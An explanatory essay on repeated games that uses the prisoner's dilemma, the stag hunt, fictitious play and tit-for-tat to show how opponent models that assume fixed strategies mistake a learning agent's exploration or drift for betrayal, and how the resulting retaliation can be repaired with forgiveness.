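# How learning agents are mistaken for defectors by models that assume fixed strategies

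## Why can an agent that is still learning look as if it has betrayed its co-player?

Firms that set prices in the same market, states bound by an arms treaty, and AI systems that share resources on behalf of different owners often deal with the same counterpart repeatedly. Each does better if it can predict its co-player, meaning the other agent, whether partner or rival. The simplest way is to assume that the co-player follows one fixed strategy and to estimate that strategy from its past behaviour. The assumption is wrong if the co-player is still learning, because it changes its strategy as it learns.

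Suppose two delivery firms each run a software agent that decides every day whether to lend spare trucks to the other firm or hold them back. Both agents have lent trucks for a hundred days, but on day 101 agent A holds back. A is still learning, so about one day in a hundred it tries a random action to find out what that action earns, and day 101 happened to be one of those days. Agent B relies on an opponent model, an estimate of how its co-player will act, that allows only for fixed strategies. Under that model, either A was always somewhat unreliable and the hundred good days were luck, or A planned from the start to cooperate until the other side depended on the trucks and then exploit it. Both explanations are wrong, but under the second A has betrayed B, and B stops lending.

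### Two games

Game theorists study such cases as repeated games, in which the same players choose actions each round, then see what the other did and receive payoffs from a fixed table. The best-known table is the prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff, and the second is its co-player's.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
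| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best response is the action or strategy that earns it the most on average, given how the co-player acts. In a single round of this game, the best response is always to defect, because if the co-player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is larger for every p.

Repeating the game changes which choices earn the most, because the co-player can react. Tit-for-tat, the standard example of a strategy that reacts, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, ten rounds of cooperation earn 30 points, while ten rounds of defection earn 14, a 5 followed by nine 1s. Cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round earns the most, 32. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) note in *SODE*, a set of tests of social behaviour in language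 models, that human players also tend to stop cooperating as a game nears its end. Planned late defection does happen, so a co-player can reasonably suspect it.

In the same tests, a language model made the fixed-strategy assumption in its written reasoning. Jung and colleagues had Qwen3, a small open model, play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs above. In round 3 of one printed example, the model worked through the single-round calculation and chose to defect. In round 14 of another, it used the history so far to estimate its opponent's chance of cooperating at about 0.5, then used that number in the same kind of calculation. This treated the opponent's chance of cooperating as constant. The opponents did follow fixed strategies, but under those strategies the chance depended on what both players had done the round before.

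In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Cooperation fails more from fear than from temptation. The version below comes from *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026), which studies how agents that learn side by side lose cooperation they had already found.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player plays safe |
|---|---|---|
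| Agent cooperates | 5, 5 | −5, 2 |
| Agent plays safe | 2, −5 | 2, 2 |

Playing safe earns 2 whatever the co-player does. If the co-player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5 on average, which exceeds 2 only when q is above 0.7. So an agent that thinks its co-player is twice as likely to cooperate as not still expects to earn more by playing safe.

The threshold is also hard for a player to detect. At q = 0.75, cooperation beats the safe action by an average of half a point per round, but each round of cooperation returns either +5 or −5, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Ganguly and colleagues point out that the average advantage shrinks to zero at the threshold while the randomness remains, so chance has the most influence when the two actions have nearly equal average payoffs.

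### Actions, policies and learning algorithms

"The agent changed" can mean that its action, its policy or its learning algorithm changed. An action is what the agent does in one round. A policy, or strategy, is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, write a policy as π(s, a), the probability of taking action a in state s. (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment.) A learning algorithm is the rule by which the agent revises its policy in response to experience.

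An agent can change at one level while staying the same at the next. Tit-for-tat may cooperate on Monday and defect on Tuesday, but on both days it follows the same policy of copying its co-player's last move. This policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change over time. Similarly, a learner's policy may change from one week to the next while its learning algorithm stays the same.

A simple learner in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, might keep a running estimate of each action's payoff and normally take the action with the higher estimate, but defect as an experiment in one round out of twenty. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. Suppose it starts with estimates of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and its co-player always cooperates. Each experimental defection then yields a payoff of 5. The first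 raises the estimate for defecting from 1 to 1.4, the second to 1.76, and the seventh to about 3.09, which is higher than the estimate for cooperating. Seven experiments take roughly 140 rounds, so the co-player sees a long run of cooperation with rare defections, followed by defection in nearly every round.

The agent's estimates rose gradually under one unchanging formula that doesn't refer to the co-player. To an observer, though, its behavior looks exactly like that of an agent that built up trust and then exploited it.

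### How the opponent model turns noise into a verdict

Even a simple opponent model can misjudge a co-player. Ganguly and colleagues give their agent a moving average. After each round, the new estimate of the co-player's chance of cooperating is (1 − α) times the old estimate, plus α if the co-player has just cooperated, so α sets how much the latest round counts. If α is 0.2 and the co-player has always cooperated, the estimate is 1. One safe move by the co-player lowers it to 0.8, and a second lowers it to 0.64, below the stag hunt's threshold. Even if two cooperative rounds separate the safe moves, the estimate falls to just under 0.70. The agent's best response to that estimate is to stop cooperating, although the co-player's underlying policy may not have changed.

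A smaller α would help against accidents. With α = 0.05 it takes seven safe moves in a row to push the estimate below 0.7. But if the co-player really has stopped cooperating, the agent goes on cooperating alone for those seven rounds and earns −5 each time where it could have had 2, a loss of 49 points against 14 for the quicker model. Ganguly and colleagues describe the same bind in general terms: an agent that adapts too fast treats exploration as defection, and one that adapts too slowly misses real signals. (An average over the whole history with equal weights, the method called fictitious play, is slower still.)

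Other opponent models sort co-players into types. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation, and a "grim" strategy that cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. The experimenters tracked the model's belief about its opponent after each sentence of its reasoning. In one game against the unconditional cooperator, the belief settled on the correct type in round 14, and the model's probability of defecting then rose sharply. The belief was accurate because the opponent's strategy was fixed. Against a learner, settling on a type in this way would give the model a confident description of a policy that the learner may already have abandoned.

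### Why simultaneous learning makes the environment move

Trial-and-error learning depends on past rewards predicting future ones. If the environment is stationary, an action that earned 4 points on average last week should earn about 4 this week. But for any one agent, the environment includes the other agents, whose behavior can change. In the stag hunt, cooperating is worth 4 points per round when the co-player cooperates with probability 0.9, but 1 point when that probability falls to 0.6. The agent's best response switches from cooperating to defecting, even though the payoff table and its own policy have stayed the same.

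*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can shift when others update their policies, even if the game and the agent's own policy stay the same. This is called non-stationarity, or the moving target problem, and it undermines the guarantees of single-agent learning algorithms. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the usual condition that a learner's updates must shrink over time, slowly enough to overcome a bad start and fast enough to settle down. Shrinking the updates this way averages out noise around a fixed target, but if the target is another learner, the agent ends up with a precise estimate of an old policy.

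When two agents learn at the same time, each one's adjustments change the behaviour the other is trying to learn. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) isolates this effect by pairing a prisoner's dilemma agent with both fixed and learning opponents. The agent learns how its opponent reacts during play and allows for slips, rounds in which a player means to do one thing and does the other. Against tit-for-tat, whose policy is fixed, it did better than a version that looked only at actions, and its cooperation never suddenly collapsed at any slip rate tested, up to 25 per cent. Paired with another learner of its own kind, it cooperated almost perfectly when there were no slips, but its cooperation rate fell to 0.25 as the slip rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent.

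Researchers have long had ways of coping with moving co-players. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sorted them into five groups in a 2017 survey, in rising order of sophistication:

1. Ignore: treat co-players as an unchanging part of the environment.
2. Forget: keep updating, and let old observations lose their weight.
3. Respond to target models: prepare in advance for a specified class of opponents.
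4. Learn models: estimate the co-player's policy from its behaviour and plan against the estimate.
5. Theory of mind: model the co-player as an agent that is itself reasoning about others.

The moving average above belongs in the list's "forget" category. The list is now mainly of historical use. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) later surveyed methods for deep neural networks, such as training agents centrally, and *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites newer methods for adapting quickly to sudden changes in a teammate's policy. Most of these methods are designed to help an agent perform well after a change. An agent can do that without knowing why its co-player changed, but it needs to know why to judge whether retaliation is deserved.

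### Three explanations for one unexpected action

A learner that has been cooperating may defect for three main reasons. The first is exploration noise, where the agent acts at random to gather information. Its policy has not changed, so it will most likely cooperate again in the next round. The second is learning drift, where the learning algorithm's updates gradually change the policy. The third is a deliberate switch, where the agent chooses a new policy for its expected effect on the interaction, such as exploiting the co-player's trust or warning the co-player.

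A single defection looks the same in all three cases. Ganguly and colleagues say that their agent, which sees only actions, cannot tell exploration from drift. This is clearly true for one round. Over many rounds, the causes can leave different patterns, and statistical tests can detect some of them, though with delays and false alarms.

What the co-player should conclude from that one round depends on which causes of defection its model includes. Mahadew and Shock work this out for slips, which resemble exploration in that the action does not reflect the policy. Suppose that slips occur at rate ε and that, before the round, the co-player puts the probability that the agent means to cooperate at p. After seeing a defection, it should think a slip more likely than a hostile intention only if p is greater than 1 − ε. If slips occur in 5 per cent of rounds, p has to be above 0.95. A co-player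 that was 90 per cent sure the agent meant to cooperate should, after one defection, put the chance of a slip at only about 32 per cent. The threshold is high because slips are rare, and the rarer they are, the more strongly a defection suggests hostility. A model that records actions but not intentions in effect sets ε to zero, so it treats every defection as intended, however much the co-player trusted the agent beforehand. Mahadew and Shock find that agents that use such models retaliate too much.

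The philosopher Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, or at least let down, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that most later writers have overlooked the possibility of being let down without being betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, which takes up Baier's contrast, says that a trustworthy party must be both competent and willing to do what others trust it to do. A learning agent that defects to explore after a hundred good rounds fails to be dependable and lets its co-player down, but the defection does not show that the agent was unwilling to cooperate.

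For "betrayal" to be the correct word, three things have to be true. There was an established pattern of cooperation. The agent departed from it in a way that gains at the co-player's expense. And it made the change on purpose, for what the change would do to the interaction. Exploration fails the third condition. So does the small learner that drifted into defection after seven experiments, although it meets the first two and costs its co-player just as much as a traitor would. (Whether an owner who deploys such a learner has thereby defected is a separate question, about responsibility.)

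The payoffs affect whether the second condition is met. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that abandons joint cooperation raises its payoff from 3 to 5, so it has a motive to defect. In the stag hunt, doing so lowers its payoff from 5 to 2. A hunter who switches to hare has usually lost confidence in the other hunter or is experimenting, so a co-player that understands the payoffs has little reason to suspect malice. The co-player still has reason to hunt hare itself if it thinks the chance of cooperation is below 0.7.

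An agent can also betray its co-player while following a policy that never changes. For example, it might plan from the start to cooperate for a hundred days and then hold back. Carrying out that plan is betrayal, because the agent chose the turn in advance for what it would gain. The second delivery firm was right that such plans exist, but it was wrong to use a model that allowed only two explanations for what happened on day 101, a plan of this kind or plain unreliability from the start.

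## What goes wrong when a player assumes that others' strategies are fixed?

The most studied model of a player who assumes fixed strategies is fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951 as a way to solve games by repeated calculation. The player counts its co-player's past actions, treats their frequencies as the probabilities of the next action, and plays a best response. If the co-player has cooperated in 95 of 100 rounds, the player estimates a 0.95 probability of cooperation. It therefore cooperates in the previous section's stag hunt, where cooperating is the best response if that probability is above 0.7. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that "fictitious" refers to the pretence that opponents follow a fixed strategy when they are adapting.

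### The belief behind the count

A Bayesian would follow this rule if it believed that its co-player cooperates in every round with the same unknown probability q, independently of everything that has happened. A Bayesian starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. Under this belief, a record of c cooperative actions in t rounds has probability q^c (1 − q)^(t − c). If the player starts by thinking every value of q equally likely, its estimate after that record is (c + 1)/(t + 2), or 0.94 after 95 cooperative actions in 100 rounds. The survey article *Belief Learning* gives the general form as a weighted average of an initial guess and the observed frequency, with weight t/(t + k) on the frequency. The larger k is, the longer the initial guess matters. Starting with every value of q equally likely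 corresponds to an initial guess of one half and k = 2.

The formula uses the totals and ignores the order of the actions. A co-player that cooperates 95 times and then plays safe 36 times in a row gets the same estimate as one that mixes the same 131 actions at random. That is correct for a biased coin, because the order of the tosses carries no information about the bias, but the order carries most of the information about a learner. More data won't fix this, because the prior gave zero probability to any strategy that changes. A co-player that cooperated with probability 0.7 would produce 36 safe moves in a row less than once in a billion billion tries, and the Bayesian would still only adjust q.

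The belief also rules out co-players that react. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) calls it naive, because each player assumes that the other's actions are independent of history, while its own depend on history in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fictitious player defects from the first round, however likely it thinks its co-player is to cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, it therefore misses the gains from lasting cooperation. Its estimate of how likely its co-player is to cooperate also falls towards zero, because its own defections provoke the defections it observes.

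Counting a co-player's past actions can work with some learners. Weinberg and Rosenschein (2004), in *Best-Response Multiagent Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, proved that if the co-player's policy approaches a limit, the observed frequencies converge to that limit, even if the policy never quite stops changing. But this result only covers the long run. Suppose a co-player cooperates in round t with probability 0.6 + 0.4/√t, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0.6. The true probability is below the stag hunt's threshold from round 17 onwards, but the observed frequency, on average, drops below it only after round 53.

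### Slow to notice harm, slower to notice repair

An abrupt change causes a longer lag. Suppose that after 95 cooperative actions in 100 rounds, the co-player starts to play safe in every round. After n more rounds the estimate is 95/(100 + n), which stays above 0.7 until n reaches 36. So the player hunts stag alone for 36 rounds, earning −5 each time when it could have earned 2, a total loss of 252 points. A counting agent that treats 36 bad rounds in a row as bad luck makes the opposite mistake from the delivery firm's agent in the previous section, which took one bad day for a betrayal.

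Suppose instead that the co-player plays safe for 100 rounds and then learns to cooperate. The estimate is then n/(100 + n), so it takes 100 rounds to reach one half and 234 to pass the 0.7 threshold. Until then, the co-player hunts stag alone and gets −5 per round. If it learns from its payoffs, it will probably give up long before round 234, and the player will count the return to safety as further evidence that its low estimate was right. The estimate takes longer to rise past the threshold than to fall below it because 0.7 is much closer to a good record than to a bad one.

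The lag also grows the longer two agents have interacted. After 950 cooperative actions in 1,000 rounds, the player must see 358 safe moves before it responds. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves more generally that if a partner commits to one action, a fictitious player eventually gives the best response, within a time proportional to the number of rounds already played.

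### Where counting settles, and where it cycles

So far only one player has been counting. If both count, each is learning while the other assumes their strategy is fixed, and it isn't obvious that play will ever settle. The natural place for it to settle is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the frequencies of the players' actions approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Koichi Miyasawa later showed the same for games with two players and two actions each, which include the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma.

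These guarantees still allow convergence to be extremely slow. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs zero-sum games in which the distance from equilibrium, measured by what the players could still gain by changing strategy, shrinks only in proportion to t^(−1/k) over t rounds, for any whole number k from 2 upwards. With 20 actions per player, k can be 4, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many rounds. With 76 actions, k can be 8, and it takes 256 times as many. When a zero-sum game has many equilibria, the frequencies can also approach the whole set without ever settling on one, according to *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026).

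Agents can do very badly even when the frequencies of their actions settle on an equilibrium. Suppose two agents each choose one of two radio channels and earn a point only if they choose the same one. The first initially thinks the second is slightly more likely to use channel 2, and the second thinks the first is slightly more likely to use channel 1, so they choose different channels. Each then updates towards the channel the other just used, so both switch and miss each other again. If the initial lean counts for less than one observation, this continues forever. Each agent uses each channel half the time, as in one of the game's equilibria, but neither ever earns a point.

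When each player has three actions, the frequencies themselves may never settle. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1964) gives the standard example. Each player chooses a number from 1 to 3. The row player wants to match the column player, while the column player wants to be one below the row player, counting 3 as one below 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
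| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time. Suppose that both count, that both begin with 1, and that a player who is indifferent repeats its last action. The column player sees row 1 and moves to column 3. Once column 3 becomes the most frequent, the row player follows to row 3. The column player then moves to column 2, the row player follows to row 2, the column player moves to column 1, and the row player returns to row 1, and the cycle repeats.

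Each stage lasts longer than the last, because new play has to outweigh a longer record before a player switches. The first nine stages last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44 and 66 rounds. Shapley showed that the ratio between successive stages tends to about 1.466, which makes each full cycle nearly ten times as long as the previous one. The latest stage therefore always makes up about a third of the history, enough to keep shifting the averages. In the 66-round stage the row player chooses row 3 every time, yet by the end the column player's estimate of the probability of row 3 is still only 42 per cent. Nachbar remarks that the cycles in such games are obvious to an outside analyst, but the players fail to detect them.

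A player could easily mistake these switches for treachery. During those 66 rounds, the row player earns 1 every time and the column player earns nothing. Then the column player changes its action, and the payoffs swap. An observer who expected fixed strategies might conclude that the column player had been lulling its co-player, when it had been applying one rule from the start. The cycling makes predictions fail, but it doesn't hurt the players' payoffs. Together they earn 1 point in every round, compared with an average of two thirds at the equilibrium.

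Shapley proved that a whole class of three-action games cycles in this way, so the cycle does not depend on these particular numbers. It occurs regardless of how the players break ties and whether they move simultaneously or in turn.

### Leading a player that counts

Fictitious play is predictable, so a co-player that knows the rule can exploit it. *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework* (Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a leader who knows both players' payoffs and a follower who counts the leader's past actions.

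| | Follower: L | Follower: B | Follower: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: U | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| Leader: D | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

If both players count each other's past actions, play settles on U and L, and the leader earns 6. If the leader always plays D, the follower learns to answer with R, and the leader earns 7. The leader does best when the follower plays B. B is not the follower's best reply to U or D alone, but it is the best reply when the leader plays U between a sixth and seven tenths of the time. So the leader plays U once, D five times, and repeats. The follower treats this cycle as a fixed strategy that chooses U with probability one sixth, so it plays B, and the leader averages 14.17.

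The follower now averages 7.83, down from 10 at the equilibrium. A follower that noticed the six-round pattern could answer U with L and D with R and average 9.17. The leader repeats this simple sequence openly, but the follower misses it because its model cannot represent sequences.

The same weakness lets a co-player exploit its good reputation. In the example of the two delivery firms, one agent might lend trucks as long as it estimates from its count that the other's reliability is above 0.7. A co-player that knew this could hold back on nearly three days in ten, indefinitely, and choose the days when holding back benefits it most. The counting agent would record this deliberate exploitation as a steady failure rate of nearly 30 per cent.

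### Forgetting faster

The usual repair is to give recent rounds more weight. *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (2021) writes the fictitious player's estimate after round t as a running average:

new estimate = (1 − 1/t) × old estimate + (1/t) × latest action,

where the latest action is 1 for cooperation and 0 otherwise. The weight on the newest round shrinks as the history grows, which is where the lag comes from. If a constant α replaces 1/t, the formula becomes the exponential average that Ganguly and colleagues gave their agent. An action from s rounds ago then has weight α(1 − α)^s, so the past fades at a steady rate and the length of the relationship stops mattering. At α = 1 only the last action counts. *Belief Learning* traces that rule to the economist Cournot, who in 1838 had each player predict that its opponent would repeat its last action.

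Faster forgetting makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the co-player's policy is always to cooperate, but it explores by playing safe in a random tenth of rounds. The right estimate is a constant 0.9, but an exponential average fluctuates around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(α/(2 − α)), which rises with α. The table shows both the benefit and the drawback of faster forgetting in the stag hunt. The second column starts from an estimate of 0.95 and the third from an estimate of 0.

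| Weighting | Safe moves before the player stops cooperating | Cooperative moves before it resumes | Wobble caused by 10% exploration (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, after 100 rounds | 36 | 234 | 0.03 |
| α = 0.05 | 6 | 24 | 0.05 |
| α = 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 0.10 |
| α = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.17 |
| α = 1 (last action only) | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

At α = 0.05, the threshold of 0.7 is about four standard deviations below the true value, and exploration hardly ever pushes the estimate that far. At α = 0.2, the threshold is about two standard deviations below, and about once every 37 rounds a co-player that explores a tenth of the time makes two safe moves close enough together to stop the player cooperating. At α = 0.5, every exploratory safe move ends cooperation for at least a round.

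A middling value such as 0.05 is clearly better than equal weights against a co-player that may change, and for many purposes it may be good enough. But the player still has only one number to adjust. It treats an experiment, a slow drift and a deliberate switch as the same kind of evidence, and the choice of α decides in advance how much of each it will tolerate. (Formal change detectors, and algorithms such as AWESOME that test whether the other players look stationary, try to escape the trade by discarding the past only when there is evidence of a break.)

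### Why a broader prior may not help

A more ambitious fix is to keep the Bayesian method but widen the prior to include strategies that react, drift or switch. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that this works if the prior gives any positive probability to the co-player's actual strategy. Players with such priors learn to predict each other, and their play comes to resemble an equilibrium, but it is hard to choose a prior that meets this condition.

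No prior lets a player learn to predict every possible opponent. Nachbar points out that for any forecasting method, there is an opponent that plays left whenever the method puts the chance of "left" at one half or less, and plays right otherwise. Against this opponent, the method's forecast is off by at least one half in every round. A player therefore has to settle for some set of plausible strategies, and Nachbar asked whether a reasonable set could contain the strategies that the players themselves would choose.

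His small example uses matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match and the second if they differ. Both believe that the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin every time. Each could learn to predict any of these three strategies, and the sensible way to use that ability is to watch the first round and then exploit what the other player showed. But this watching strategy is not one of the three. Suppose both adopt it, and both show heads in round 1. From then on the first player shows heads and the second shows tails. The first player has now seen heads followed only by tails, so it rules out "always heads" and "always tails" and concludes that its opponent is tossing a coin. It therefore has no reason to change, and it loses every round after the first.

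Nachbar proved that adding more strategies to the list does not remove the problem. His theorem concerns two players who know the payoffs of an infinitely repeated game, value later rounds less than earlier ones, and choose exact best responses to their beliefs. The list must be what Nachbar calls neutral, which roughly means that it doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats the two players alike, contains trivial variants of each strategy on it, and isn't limited to randomized strategies. Then, in games where no action is always at least as good as the alternatives, and if the players are impatient enough, no beliefs let a player both learn to predict every strategy on the list and find a best response that is also on the list. In matching pennies and many other games, this holds however patient the players are. In the published version (1997), Nachbar concludes that when players with beliefs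 this broad choose best responses, each chooses a strategy that the other had ruled out completely.

The theorem is an obstacle to a general account of how players learn to reach equilibrium, but Nachbar says explicitly that it does not make failure certain or even likely. It does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is always the better action within a round. It covers the stag hunt if the players are impatient enough, but Norman (2022) replies to that case in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*. To reach equilibrium, players need only be able to learn the optimal strategies, not every strategy on the list. Norman shows that this weaker requirement can be met in many of the games Nachbar covered, including coordination games.

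Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, place no restriction on beliefs. In their example, two people play matching pennies every day for treats, and the treat depends on which coins come up. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat. If the player who wants a match predicts tails, they will play tails. A co-player who predicts well will foresee this and play heads, which makes the first prediction wrong. Both can be right only if at least one of them randomises, and a perfectly rational player randomises only when they value both options exactly equally. Tastes vary continuously, while any history of play allows only finitely many predictions, so the chance of an exact tie is zero.

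That argument, due to James Jordan, covers players who think one round ahead. Foster and Young extend it to players with any degree of foresight short of perfect patience. They start from two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to mix all their actions, and add small random amounts to the payoffs once, before play begins. Each player knows only its own payoffs and learns only from observed actions. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rules they use. A player would count as learning to predict even if it made some bad forecasts, as long as they became rare enough.

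The result depends on exact optimisation, because a player that tolerates tiny losses can randomise even when its options aren't exactly tied. It also concerns forecasts of the next round rather than long-run averages, which even fictitious play gets right in matching pennies. Most importantly for cooperation, the main theorem applies only to games in which each player wants to be unpredictable. In the stag hunt, by contrast, two players who expect each other to cooperate are both right and both do best by cooperating, and this remains true if the payoffs change slightly.

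## How does one misreading turn into lasting retaliation?

Suppose the two delivery firms' agents both follow tit-for-tat, and on day 101 agent A holds back its trucks by accident. On day 102 B copies that move and holds back, while A copies B's move from day 101 and lends. On day 103 A holds back in reply and B lends. The pattern continues because every later defection is a reply to the other agent's defection the day before. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first section, each agent now alternates between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, down from 3 before the accident.

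The alternation lasts until the next accident, which is equally likely to come from either agent. If the agent whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both have defected, and they go on defecting for 1 point each. If the agent whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both have cooperated, and the retaliation ends.

Suppose both players use tit-for-tat, and each move has a small probability ε of being the opposite of what the player intended. A's move in one round copies B's move in the previous round, which copied A's move in the round before that, and so on. If the probability of cooperation is p in one round, it is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) in the next. If both players start by cooperating, the probability after t rounds is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^t, which tends to one half however small ε is. The two players' moves in any one round come from separate chains of copies, so they are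 independent, and in the long run each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time. The long-run average payoff is therefore (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

The error rate affects only how long the decline takes. At 1 per cent, each player's chance of cooperating falls to three quarters after 34 rounds. At 0.1 per cent, this takes about 350 rounds. This is why tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels, as *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) reports.

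Tit-for-tat players occasionally return to cooperation by chance, but two grim players never do, because each stops cooperating for good once either has defected. With 1 per cent errors, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average, and from then on each player earns about 1.03 per round. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) compares grim with a variant that differs only in forgiving first-round defections. When players are patient and mistakes are rare, grim can take over a mixed population of the two only if almost everyone starts out playing it.

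### When the punished player is learning

A tit-for-tat player never changes its rule, so it stops retaliating as soon as the echo ends, but a learner can have a different policy after the same episode. Suppose the small learner from the first section, again with starting estimates of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, tries one defection as an experiment. Its co-player plays grim and punishes it from the next round onwards.

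| Round | Learner's move | Payoff | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects (experiment) | 5 | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| 2 | Cooperates | 0 | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | Cooperates | 0 | 2.43 | 1.40 |
| 8 | Cooperates | 0 | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| 9 | Cooperates | 0 | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| 10 | Defects (policy) | 1 | 1.29 | 1.36 |

The punishment arrives while the learner is cooperating, so the learner lowers its estimate for cooperation. Its estimate for defection stays high, even though a defection triggered the punishment. By round 10 the learner prefers to defect. Apart from later experiments, it then cooperates only in rounds 14, 20 and 33, when its estimates briefly favor cooperation again. Each time it earns nothing, and its estimate for cooperation drops further.

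From round 10, the co-player's prediction that the learner will defect is nearly always right, but its explanation is still wrong. The learner did not plan to exploit anyone in round 1, and its later defections are not evidence that it did, because the punishment caused them. The co-player had better evidence in rounds 2 to 9, when the learner cooperated eight times in a row and got nothing in return. An agent that had just decided to exploit its co-player would have little reason to do that, but a grim player does not use this evidence.

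Even against a co-player that never punished, this learner drifted into defection, but it took seven experiments and about 140 rounds. With punishment, it took one experiment and eight rounds. Punishment could have had the opposite effect on a learner that keeps separate estimates for different situations and counts later payoffs as well as immediate ones, because such a learner can discover that defection leads to punishment. Whether retaliation discourages defection therefore depends on what the learner treats as the cause of a bad payoff, which the co-player usually can't observe.

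In the stag hunt, the co-player had no need to deter the learner, because a learner that expects 5 from cooperating and 2 from playing safe has no reason to repeat the safe action after trying it once and earning 2. Suppose the co-player is alarmed by that one trial and plays safe for four rounds. The learner's estimate for cooperating falls from 5 to 4, 3.1, 2.29 and then 1.56, which is below 2, so the learner starts playing safe too. If the co-player had resumed cooperating one round earlier, the learner would still have been cooperating. If it resumes after the fourth round, the learner finds out only when it experiments with cooperating. The learner needs two successful experiments, which take about 40 rounds if it experiments in one round out of twenty. Over that time, the co-player earns about 260 points less than it would have by playing safe.

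Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, came to a similar view from designing players for a noisy prisoner's dilemma tournament. They found cooperation hard to rebuild once both sides were defecting, and judged a few unanswered defections to be a cheaper mistake than ending cooperation. (Their program used the waiting time to judge whether a suspicious move was an accident or a change of policy.)

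Learning can also lead to cooperation. In *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, Kraines and Kraines (1993) found that a family of strategies that adjust their chance of cooperating through reward and punishment develops mutual cooperation with a wide variety of opponents. But in *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise*, Kraines and Kraines (1995) found that mutants that learn much faster than the rest of the population overreact and fail to spread, and that slower learners also fail to spread.

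### Ways of ending the quarrel, and what they cost

The simplest way to end the retaliation is to leave some defections unanswered. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates whenever its co-player has just cooperated, and cooperates with probability g when its co-player has just defected. A larger g ends retaliation sooner but makes defection more tempting, and if g is too large, a co-player gains by defecting.

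A co-player that defects once earns 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. When it cooperates again in the next round, it meets a defection with probability 1 − g and earns 0 instead of 3. Its average loss is 3(1 − g), which is at least 2 if g is no more than one third. A co-player that always defects averages 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g per round, which is below 3 if g is less than one half. The first limit is stricter, so g can be as high as one third without defection raising the co-player's score.

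When g is one third, a player forgives a defection one time in three, which ends the cycle of retaliation, so an accident leads to two retaliations on average. At an error rate of 1 per cent, two generous players cooperate 97 per cent of the time and average 2.97 points per round. Even at 10 per cent they average 2.74, while two tit-for-tat players still average 2.25. Molander concluded that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without the risk of exploitation, which is true in the sense that a co-player can't earn more by exploiting the generosity than by cooperating. But against a co-player that always defects, a generous player averages two thirds of a point per round, a third of a point less than plain tit-for-tat would earn.

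The calculation also assumes a co-player that connects its loss with the defection a round earlier. The small learner above doesn't, so generosity would slow its drift into defection but not stop it.

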